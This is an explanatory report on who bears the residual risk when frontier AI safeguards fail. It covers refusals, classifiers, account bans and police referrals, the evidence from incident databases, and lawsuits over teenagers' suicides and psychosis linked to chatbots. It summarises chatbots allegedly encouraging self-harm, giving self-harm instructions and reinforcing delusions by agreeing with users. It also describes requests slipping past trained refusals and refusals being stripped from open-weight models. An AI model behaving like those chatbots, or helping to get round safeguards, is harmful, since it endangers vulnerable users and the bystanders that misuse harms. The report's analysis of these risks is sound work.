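# Who bears the residual risk when frontier AI safeguards fail

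## What is residual risk, and who can it fall on?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the products that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, correct a computer program and explain a diagnosis, while older systems usually did one job each. ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, is a familiar example. The developer is the organisation that builds a model, the deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or service, and users are the people or organisations that choose to use the system. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that OpenAI builds for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT.

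A model that helps engineers find flaws in their own software can also help criminals find flaws in other people's. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures for stopping an AI system from causing harm, including learned refusals and reports to the police. Some harm still gets through, and it may fall on people who never used the product or had any say in how strong its safeguards would be.

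### The layers of protection

The innermost layer is in the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it declines requests such as a plan for an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, calls human approval a flawed proxy for good behaviour and notes that attackers keep finding requests that a trained model will still answer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that its model Astra refused 91.5% of a set of test requests for forbidden hacking help, all of them attempts to get past its training, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got past this layer therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%.

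Filters, often called classifiers, are programs separate from the model that check what the user sends and what the model is about to send back. They can block an answer that the model would have given. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against both accidents and misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks still get past them.

Account monitoring looks at behaviour over a longer period. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that a single message may seem harmless when a pattern across several conversations does not. The company runs automated checks on user content and behaviour, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. When a check flags an account, trained reviewers read the activity in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, investigate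 further or ban the user. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists milder steps, such as warnings and limits on access, and gives users a way to appeal. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), users can lose access for getting around a safeguard. However, the reviewers depend heavily on the automated checks. For the sexual exploitation of children, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* explains that human experts look only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse, so they do not see abuse that the classifier misses.

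Banning a user does not protect the person that user may be planning to attack, so the outermost layer of safeguards is a human decision to warn somebody. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. At first it did so for signs of acute distress, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reported in July that breaches of its rules on violence would also be covered. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is most of the dangerous cases or a small part of them. OpenAI reports child abuse material far more often, with 126,597 reports to the US clearing house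 for such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

Engineers call stacking independent layers of protection defence in depth. How much it helps depends on whether the layers miss different things. Suppose that refusals and a filter each stop 90% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of requests get past both. If they miss the same requests, 10% get through, the same as with refusals alone.

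Developers could make every layer as strict as possible, but that would hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer networks. Developers therefore have to choose how strict to make each safeguard, and some risk remains because somebody judged that removing it would hinder legitimate work too much.

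### Risk before and after safeguards

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Inherent risk is the risk a system would pose with no safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *residual risk* in nearly the same words. The idea is much older than AI. For example, drivers who wear seat belts still get hurt in crashes, but less often and less badly.

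Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013) entry, part of the vocabulary of the international standards body for electrical engineering, distinguishes the risk left after a product's designer has taken protective measures from the risk left after the user has also taken theirs. With a power tool, for example, the maker fits a guard and the owner wears goggles. The same distinction applies when an insurer adds its own filters to a chatbot. But it leaves out bystanders, who can't take either step and may not be protected by measures such as seat belts that protect only the user.

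Safety engineers also speak of a "risk owner". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), holds that some risks always remain and that the risk owner decides whether to accept them or spend more on reducing them. Frontier developers already make such decisions. OpenAI's rules, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), call for an assessment of the "residual risk of severe harm" from a planned deployment. Owning a risk in this sense means having the authority to accept it, but any resulting injury can happen to someone else.

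Residual risk is different from marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what the world already faced. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could estimate marginal risk. The developer first estimates the harm people would do without the AI assistant, based on how long an attack would take them and how much time they would be willing to spend. The developer then estimates the harm with the assistant available and its safeguards working, and subtracts the first estimate from the second. A product can leave substantial residual risk but add little marginal risk if the same help is easy to find elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

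### How safeguards fail

A safeguard failure is a case where harm could follow because a safeguard was missing, let something past, or raised an alarm that nobody acted on. Safeguards fail in four ways, which need different repairs.

Sometimes the safeguard never existed. Hoffmann describes apps built solely to produce fake nude images of real people. The developer and the user want the same thing, so the developer has no reason to build in a refusal. Many harmful tools of this type are narrow programs well short of the frontier, but general-purpose models have gaps too. Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards vary widely between developers.

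In other cases a safeguard exists but a request gets past it. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of test requests, although a filter might have caught some of them in real use. Hoffmann cites reports by Microsoft and OpenAI that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT to prepare deceptive messages to their targets, against the developer's intentions.

People can also fail to act, or do too little, after a safeguard detects a danger. Jeong Ho-seon (정호선, 2026), a lawyer, describes such a case in an *AI & Law* column for the Korean news site inews24. In June 2025, OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and suspended the account, but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and injured 27. OpenAI says the conversations justified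 a suspension but did not meet its higher internal standard for a police report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since written that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Jeong cautions that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, or that a report would have prevented the killings. Still, the automated system detected the activity, and the gap was in the human decision that followed.

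The fourth way arises with open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its answers, and some developers let anyone download them. Anyone with a copy can remove the trained refusals and run the model on their own computer, outside the developer's filters, account checks and bans, so several layers of safeguards are lost at once. Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release is irreversible. A developer can add a missing safeguard to its own service, retrain a model that answers too readily or lower its threshold for calling the police, but it cannot recall the downloaded copies or make their holders install an update.

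### Users, bystanders, workers and countries

Harm that gets past safeguards can fall on four groups. Users, who chose the system, can be harmed by its advice or by other interactions with it. Bystanders are people or organisations that did not choose to use an AI system but are harmed by it or by someone else's use of it, such as the target of a fraud or a company whose network an attacker enters with a model's help. Workers carry risk through their jobs, for instance when an employer brings in an AI system or when AI takes over some of their tasks. Countries as a whole can carry risk through public services, infrastructure and state budgets, even if few of their residents use the product.

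One person can belong to several groups. A nurse who asks a chatbot about her tax return is a user. If criminals then use another model to help shut down her hospital's computers, she is a bystander to that attack. The attack also harms her as a worker by doubling her workload, and if the state runs the hospital, the country pays for the repairs. For any one event, a person is either a user of the system involved or a bystander, but people in both groups can also be workers and belong to an affected country. Adding up the harm to all four groups would therefore count some people twice.

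### Expected harm to each group

A safeguard failure is not yet a harm. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether an AI system may go into use, builds on this distinction. He writes the expected loss from a technical failure as the product of three factors: the probability that the failure occurs, the probability that it leads to harm after the controls have acted, and the average severity of the harm. Deliberate misuse he treats separately, since a system can work exactly as its makers intended and still serve someone's bad purpose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that expected harm should be the basic measure for misuse as well. A similar chain of factors works there if it starts from attempts, and splitting the final factor by group shows where the harm lands:

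expected harm to a group = harmful attempts × share that gets through × chance that harm follows × average harm to that group

In symbols, for a group *g*, this is *H*(*g*) = *N* × *q* × *h* × *s*(*g*). Only the last factor differs between groups.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people make 1,000,000 harmful attempts a month on an AI system. Its safeguards block 99% of them, and 10,000 get through. Of those, 1% lead to harm, which makes 100 harmful events. Each event hurts an average of 0.2 users and 3 bystanders, so the month's total is 20 users and 300 bystanders. The table also shows the inherent risk, with no safeguards, and the residual risk for a better system that blocks 99.9% of attempts.

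| Attempts blocked | Attempts that get through | Harmful events | Users hurt | Bystanders hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 30 |

The better safeguard spares 288 people a month, but the ratio stays at 15 bystanders for every user because *N*, *q* and *h* are the same for both groups and cancel out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* suggests measures such as expected deaths or financial damage per year. A developer that reports only such a total can show a large, real improvement without revealing who is still harmed.

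The ratio of bystanders to users hurt changes when a safeguard works better on some kinds of event than on others. Suppose that 20 of the 100 events in the middle row each hurt one user and nobody else, while the other 80 hurt an average of 3.75 bystanders each, which leaves the overall averages unchanged. If the developer adds a feature that helps people in distress and halves the number of events of the first kind, the number of users hurt falls from 20 to 10. The number of bystanders hurt stays at 300, so the ratio doubles to 30 to 1. Among real safeguards, crisis resources in a chat protect the user, while a call to the police mostly protects other people.

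Better blocking may also change who gets through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* models safeguards partly as adding to the time misuse takes, which deters people unwilling to spend it. If those who persist are more skilled or more determined, each success could be more likely to cause harm even as successes become fewer, and the toll would then fall by less than the table suggests.

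The number of attempts matters as much as the share that safeguards block. If attempts grew tenfold while blocking improved from 99% to 99.9%, 20 users and 300 bystanders would again be hurt that month. We therefore cannot estimate the number of victims from a test's refusal rate, such as Astra's 91.5%, unless we also know how many people try and what happens after they succeed.

An average also doesn't show how large single events are. An average of 300 bystanders harmed a month could mean a steady run of small frauds, or one disaster every ten years that hurts 36,000 people. Srivastava therefore separates expected loss from tail loss, the loss in the rare worst cases. He also declines to add up harms that have no common unit, which a count of "people hurt" does when it counts a stolen password the same as a death.

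## What do incident records show about who is harmed?

The ratio of 15 bystanders to every user in the example above came from invented numbers. Finding the real ratio would require recording harmful events as they happen and noting whom each one hurts. In aviation, specialist teams do this after a crash. For AI, researchers rely on incident databases, which are public collections of reported events that link an AI system to harm. Most of the reports are news stories.

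### The three main databases

Sean McGregor set up the AI Incident Database so that companies could learn from past failures, as he explained in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). Anyone can submit a published report, which an editor attaches to an existing incident or uses to open a new one, so one incident may have dozens of reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI, but they do not investigate whether the allegation is true. By September 2026, incident numbers on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached 1,697.

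A near miss counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor would include a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but would usually leave out one where the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The database therefore contains almost no cases in which a system's own safeguards worked.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public and has people review them. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" (quoted in Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*).

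The third database belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and is compiled almost entirely by software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the roughly 1,000 daily events that involve AI. An event is an incident if the AI led to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could have. Another model identifies who was affected from three articles per event. The OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. It also warns that an article published more than four days after an event is likely to be recorded as a separate event. A lawsuit filed months later could therefore add a second entry, whereas the editors of the AI Incident Database would attach it to the first.

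These differences strongly affect any sample. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cautions researchers to check how a database was built before counting anything in it. It also argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

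### Generative AI harms mostly bystanders

The most direct evidence on bystanders comes from Li and colleagues, who studied incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video). This category is wider than frontier AI and includes face-swapping apps and voice cloners. Some of the incidents predate ChatGPT. The researchers selected 499 incidents by hand from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They excluded the OECD monitor because software selects its entries and it defines an incident more broadly. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest independently and resolved every disagreement by discussion.

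For each incident, the researchers recorded up to two harmed groups, up to two harms and every contributing failure. They separated people and organisations that intentionally interact with the system from those that do not. This roughly matches the distinction between users and bystanders, but the interacting group also includes developers and deployers, and the non-interacting group can include communities or society as a whole.

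Most of the incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Individuals other than the user were harmed most often, followed by society at large and then individual users. The most common harms were to autonomy, which here means control over one's own identity and work. These accounted for 178 cases, including 108 of impersonation or identity theft and 69 in which people lost rights over their work or likeness. In all but one of the 178, the victim was someone other than the user. Political and economic harms fell on society in all but one of 106 cases. Only damage to reputation tended to affect users.

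The failures behind the incidents support the same conclusion. The table below can count an incident in more than one row, and it omits five failure types with seven or fewer cases each.

| Type of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud or fake sexual images | 198 |
| Collecting or using data without proper consent | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use, where people expected human work | 80 |
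| Hallucination, a false statement presented as fact | 56 |
| Output that does not fit the context, such as gibberish | 36 |
| Poor training data | 25 |
| Improper use, such as a professional not checking the output | 23 |
| Weakness against prompts designed to cause misbehaviour | 19 |
| Failure of a safeguard | 13 |

The 13 is better read as the number of cases in which a broken safeguard became part of the public story. Comparing it with the 198 does not show that safeguards seldom fail. Li and colleagues recorded a safeguard failure when a safety feature broke down or caused a new problem. If somebody made fake nudes with an app that never had a safeguard, the case would appear under malicious use. So would many cases in which a safeguard existed but reporters did not mention it. Prompts that get past a model's training have their own row, and adding it brings the total to at most 32.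 The researchers also suspect that the press under-reports safeguard problems, partly because companies do not have to publish the results of their own tests.

Hallucination was most often associated with harm to users, while malicious or undisclosed use was most often associated with harm to everyone else. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of what a model can and cannot do mainly address harms to users. Harms to others depend on what people do with the output, which these tests do not measure. They stress that their analysis shows associations and cannot establish causes.

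Two of their coding rules could have shifted the results. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, the coders assumed the worst. For example, one chatbot persuaded its user to have her dog put down, and they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong and she had suffered badly. By contrast, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' own disclosures, codes only harm that the sources report as having occurred, although an allegation in a lawsuit is enough. When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe and judged severity partly by the size of the group affected, which favours "society" over a single user. Neither rule seems likely to overturn a result as lopsided as the one for impersonation, which by its nature nearly always harms someone other than the user.

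### Other kinds of AI give a more even split

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) covered all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of 10 March 2025. Their sample includes car crashes, social media feeds and police software as well as chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). They found harm to the public in 39% of incidents, to users in 35% and to vulnerable people in 34%.

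The percentages add up to more than 100 because one incident can harm several groups and one person can belong to more than one. In this study, "the public" means people harmed during ordinary activities they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital. A child harmed at school counts as both public and vulnerable. Bystanders also appear in other categories, including impersonated celebrities and "participants", who encounter an AI system only because they applied for a job or entered a shop. The share of incidents that harmed bystanders could therefore be higher than the 39%.

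An older study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024), found nearly the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. It used language models to sort 639 incidents by the type of harm, where it originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues, the vast majority of those incidents harmed the person interacting directly with the AI system, and most of the harm was not malicious. Both studies found that harms to autonomy are the most common.

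Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of AI. The 639 incidents covered all kinds of systems, including driver-assistance systems, whose failures put the driver at risk. An image generator can harm the person it depicts even when it works correctly. Li and colleagues cite a study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues, which also found that most harms did not affect the person operating the system. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which classifies records from the AI Incident Database, shows that the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, so bystanders should make up more of the people harmed in a newer sample.

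But the type of AI can't fully explain the difference, because Richards and colleagues also studied all kinds of AI and found harm to users in only 35% of incidents. Some of the difference probably comes from how the studies label people. Richards and colleagues would label a job applicant rejected by an AI system as a participant, because she never signed up to use the system. A language model classifying the same incident could easily label her as having interacted directly with the system. The 2024 result may therefore include many people who had no real choice about the AI they dealt with, in which case the studies disagree less than they seem to.

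*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) reports 816 annotations that invited experts made on AIAAIC incidents between 14 March and 11 April 2024. Harm to human rights and civil liberties had the highest counts, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users. Physical harm had 22 for vulnerable groups and 14 for users. For harm to autonomy, users came first with 29, followed by artists and other creators with 15, while workers had 5. Several experts could annotate the same incident, so incidents with more annotators weigh more in these counts. The experts could also mark a harm as potential.

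The same study proposes a score for deciding which harms to tackle first. It ranks nine groups by how severe harm to them is, from 1 to 9, and measures an area under a curve built from those ranks. With nine groups, the area works out as:

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − ½) ÷ 9

Vei and colleagues scored harms using a ranking of affected groups that they call illustrative, with the general public at the top and artists at the bottom. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial harm lowest, at 0.51. Swapping a few neighbouring groups barely changed the order of the harms, but when the researchers allowed any ranking, the score for political and economic harm could range from 0.13 to 0.86. The result therefore depends on a judgement about whose harm is worse, which cannot be derived from incident data.

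### Which victims get a response

An incident can be recorded without anyone answering for the harm. Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports that contain a public response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found the tag on 163 reports covering 48 of the 962 incidents. They read the reports and found that only five met the database's own definition of an official response. Many of the others described the reactions of victims, campaigners or lawmakers. Some contained only a comment obtained by a journalist, which often blamed the user or another company.

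Organisations seem to get a stronger response than individuals do when an AI incident harms them. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter, the company published a blog post. When a later incident harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues rightly call this evidence tentative, since the two incidents differed in more than who was harmed.

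Knowing who was responsible also doesn't help victims much. The same organisation had both built and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, four in five of which involved deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% (about 14) of those with a response. Their victims mostly got public outcry and demands for new laws, which may have been louder because there was nobody to hold to account. Richards and colleagues were more worried by how little response there was when governments used AI on the public, even after wrongful arrests.

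*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analyses 9,705 news articles from three incident datasets and covers only responses that the media reported. It would miss private settlements and fixes that companies made without announcing them.

### Counting incidents, people or deaths

Most of these studies count incidents, but counting something else, such as deaths, can reverse the answer. Suppose a database holds three records: a user dies after following a chatbot's advice, someone makes fake sexual images of 1,000 people, and a criminal uses a cloned voice to defraud a firm. Two of the three incidents harmed non-users, but the only person who died was a user.

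| What one counts | Users | Bystanders | Users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| People | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Bystanders were harmed in twice as many incidents as users. Users were also a very small share of the people harmed, but everyone who died was a user. The defrauded firm counts as a bystander in the incident total and is absent from the counts of people and deaths, although it would account for most of the total if the measure were money lost.

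Even the first row depends on how editors divide events into incidents. Atherton and McGregor allow them to record a campaign as one incident, as separate episodes, or both. If the fake images came from 20 schools and each school had its own record, bystanders would be the people harmed in 21 of 22 incidents instead of two of three, even though the harm would be the same.

The real data have the same problem. The 499 incidents studied by Li and colleagues include nine cases of physical harm and five of loss of life, compared with 108 of impersonation. The finding that most incidents harm bystanders therefore mainly reflects impersonation, political manipulation and similar harms. Five cases are too few to show whether most of the people who die are bystanders. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a reporting form with separate boxes for the number of users and non-users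 affected. If reporters filled in both, the second row of the table could be produced for real incidents.

### Harm that never becomes a record

What enters these databases depends mostly on news coverage. Richards and colleagues note that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, that people submit only a small fraction of the published stories, and that almost all of the stories in the AI Incident Database are in English. A few submitters have each contributed hundreds of reports, so the database reflects their interests. For example, seven incidents concern police use of a single gunshot-detection product. If someone is defrauded with a cloned voice in a country whose newspapers no submitter reads, the case will probably not be recorded.

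*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents and found that neither developers nor users report enough. Li and colleagues suspect that deepfakes are over-represented, because the public understands them easily, and that people hide their unauthorised use of AI at work or in universities. Over-representing deepfakes would make harm to bystanders look more common than it is. Hidden use probably makes it look less common, since undisclosed use is one of the failures most often associated with harm to people other than the user. The scarcity of non-English stories has no clear effect on the balance between users and bystanders, because it leaves out both.

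There is also no count of how much people use AI, so nobody can adjust the number of AI incidents for use. Aviation deaths can be adjusted for the miles that passengers fly, and by that measure they have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's website. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, wrote that reports in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the total for 2024. More use, more press interest and more dangerous systems could each explain the increase.

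Without such a count, a group's share of the incidents is a poor guide to its members' risk. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 900 million do not, and that in one year 50 incidents each hurt one user and 100 each hurt one bystander. Bystanders are the victims in two thirds of the incidents, but a user's chance of being hurt is higher, at one in 2 million compared with one in 9 million for a bystander. In the formula from the previous section, incident records capture some of the harmful events at the end of the chain, but not the number of attempts, *N*, or the share that gets past the safeguards, *q*.

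Slow harms are also missing because both databases that Li and colleagues used treat an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC requires it to be sudden. A gradual loss of work for illustrators, for example, has no single date. The 499 incidents include only one case each of job loss, addiction and over-reliance on AI, surely more because of how the databases define an incident than because these harms are rare. Li and colleagues think that some cumulative harms, such as psychological isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall largely on users. Others would fall on artists who never used the tools. Recording slow harms might therefore raise or lower the share of recorded harm that falls on users.

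### What experts believe

Researchers can also ask experts who is at risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can revise their ratings. For each of 24 risks, from fraud to AI-assisted weapons, the experts rated on a five-point scale how vulnerable seven groups were and how responsible each group was for dealing with the risk.

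| Group | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4–5 | at most 3 |
| Affected stakeholders, such as the public and employees subject to AI decisions | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose models | 3–4 | 4–5 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. The companies that supply computing power and data scored only 2 for vulnerability on most risks. The experts therefore think the danger falls mostly on people who can do little about it.

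These ratings are opinions about the years up to 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe their severity estimates as a summary of expert belief, not of real-world frequencies. The experts agreed most at the extremes. Of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, 81% met the study's standard for consensus, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. But participants had seen each other's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 272 independent judgements would be. Because users and the public both received the highest rating, the study cannot show which of the two suffers more.

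The experts also worried about different dangers from those in the databases. Asked for their three greatest concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Cyberattacks account for 11 of the harms that Li and colleagues coded. Even assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Incident databases cannot confirm or refute these estimates because they record only events that have already happened.

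## Which users are harmed when protections fail?

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated users as a single group. But a chatbot that is harmless to a student checking her algebra may be dangerous to one thinking about suicide. The worst harms that users and their families have reported are self-harm and delusions, and some of those users were children. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from lawsuits, which present one side's account long before a court tests it.

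### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations show possible signs of a crisis. The company looked for signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy and mood), explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent, and unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when the estimates came out, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

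| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal plans or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The last column assumes that the rates stayed the same as ChatGPT grew. Some people belong in more than one row, so with 800 million users the number of different people could be from 1.2 million to nearly 3 million. These figures are weekly, and the total for a year would be much higher if different people were in crisis each week.

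OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that small changes in method could alter them a lot, because a detector for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 500 in every million users are suicidal, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the measured rate would be about 0.15%, three times the true rate of 0.05%. A detector that missed most cases would instead understate the rate.

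These figures also don't count people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and a good answer may have helped some of them. To estimate the harm, we would need to know how often they got a bad answer. OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers about self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after. In its published tests, the updated model gave satisfactory answers in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But if even 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal intent each week got an answer that made things worse, that would be 12,000 people.

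### Three deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had been struggling with his mental health, died by suicide in 2024. He had been talking to a character on Character.AI, a service where users chat with AI versions of fictional people, celebrities or romantic partners. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, along with its two founders and Google. She and her lawyers argued that the company had recklessly released a product to the public, including teenagers, despite known risks, Futurism reported. By their account, the main failure was a missing safeguard. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Character.AI only later restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis.

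Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group that represented Garcia, welcomed her conclusions that Garcia had sufficiently alleged Google's knowledge of the harms and that the founders had to answer in her court. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, and the court never decided whether they were. ABC17 News reported that in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it.

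Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025, after Garcia had sued, Character.AI's chatbots were still encouraging users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi tried to reproduce that behaviour in October 2026 and could not. This suggests that the newer safeguards have some effect, but one reporter's test is not enough to establish how much.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, by contrast, an existing safeguard allegedly failed. OpenAI trains its models to respond safely to people at risk and direct them to crisis helplines. Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and gave him instructions, according to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains their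 argument that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI introduced parental controls, which might have alerted them, five months after his death.

In a general response to the lawsuits over mental health, OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement because the cases involve "many factors and circumstances" that plaintiffs often leave out of their first filings. That is a fair caution about any complaint, but it does not explain what happened to Adam. In February 2026, a California court brought his parents' case together with eleven others (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The order lets one judge manage all twelve cases but does not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

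The family of Mathias Habib, who was 15, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, Mathias was a healthy boy at the top of his class with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His lawyers add that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. Their announcement does not include the dates of the conversations, so it is unclear which of OpenAI's newer protections for teenagers applied to him. No court has ruled on the claims, and OpenAI responded publicly that week with a general statement about its protections for young users.

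If the family's account is accurate, safeguards can miss a danger that shows only in a pattern over weeks, and helplines cannot fix that. A message about wanting to die can trigger a crisis response, but a discussion of whether life is worth living could be homework. OpenAI calls recognising such risks "a difficult, long-term challenge".

### Reinforced delusions

A chatbot can also feed a delusion simply by agreeing with it. Two other plaintiffs who sued in October, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Their lawyers say both are recovering. In an earlier case, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled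 Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

These are allegations, but OpenAI's own tests make them easier to believe. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, again chosen because they were difficult. An automated grader rated the answers satisfactory only 27% of the time for the version released in August 2025, and 92% of the time for the version OpenAI described in October. Clinicians who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers. Even so, the August version failed in nearly three quarters of the hard cases, where vulnerable users most needed protection, while hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

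### Are minors and people with mental illness at higher risk?

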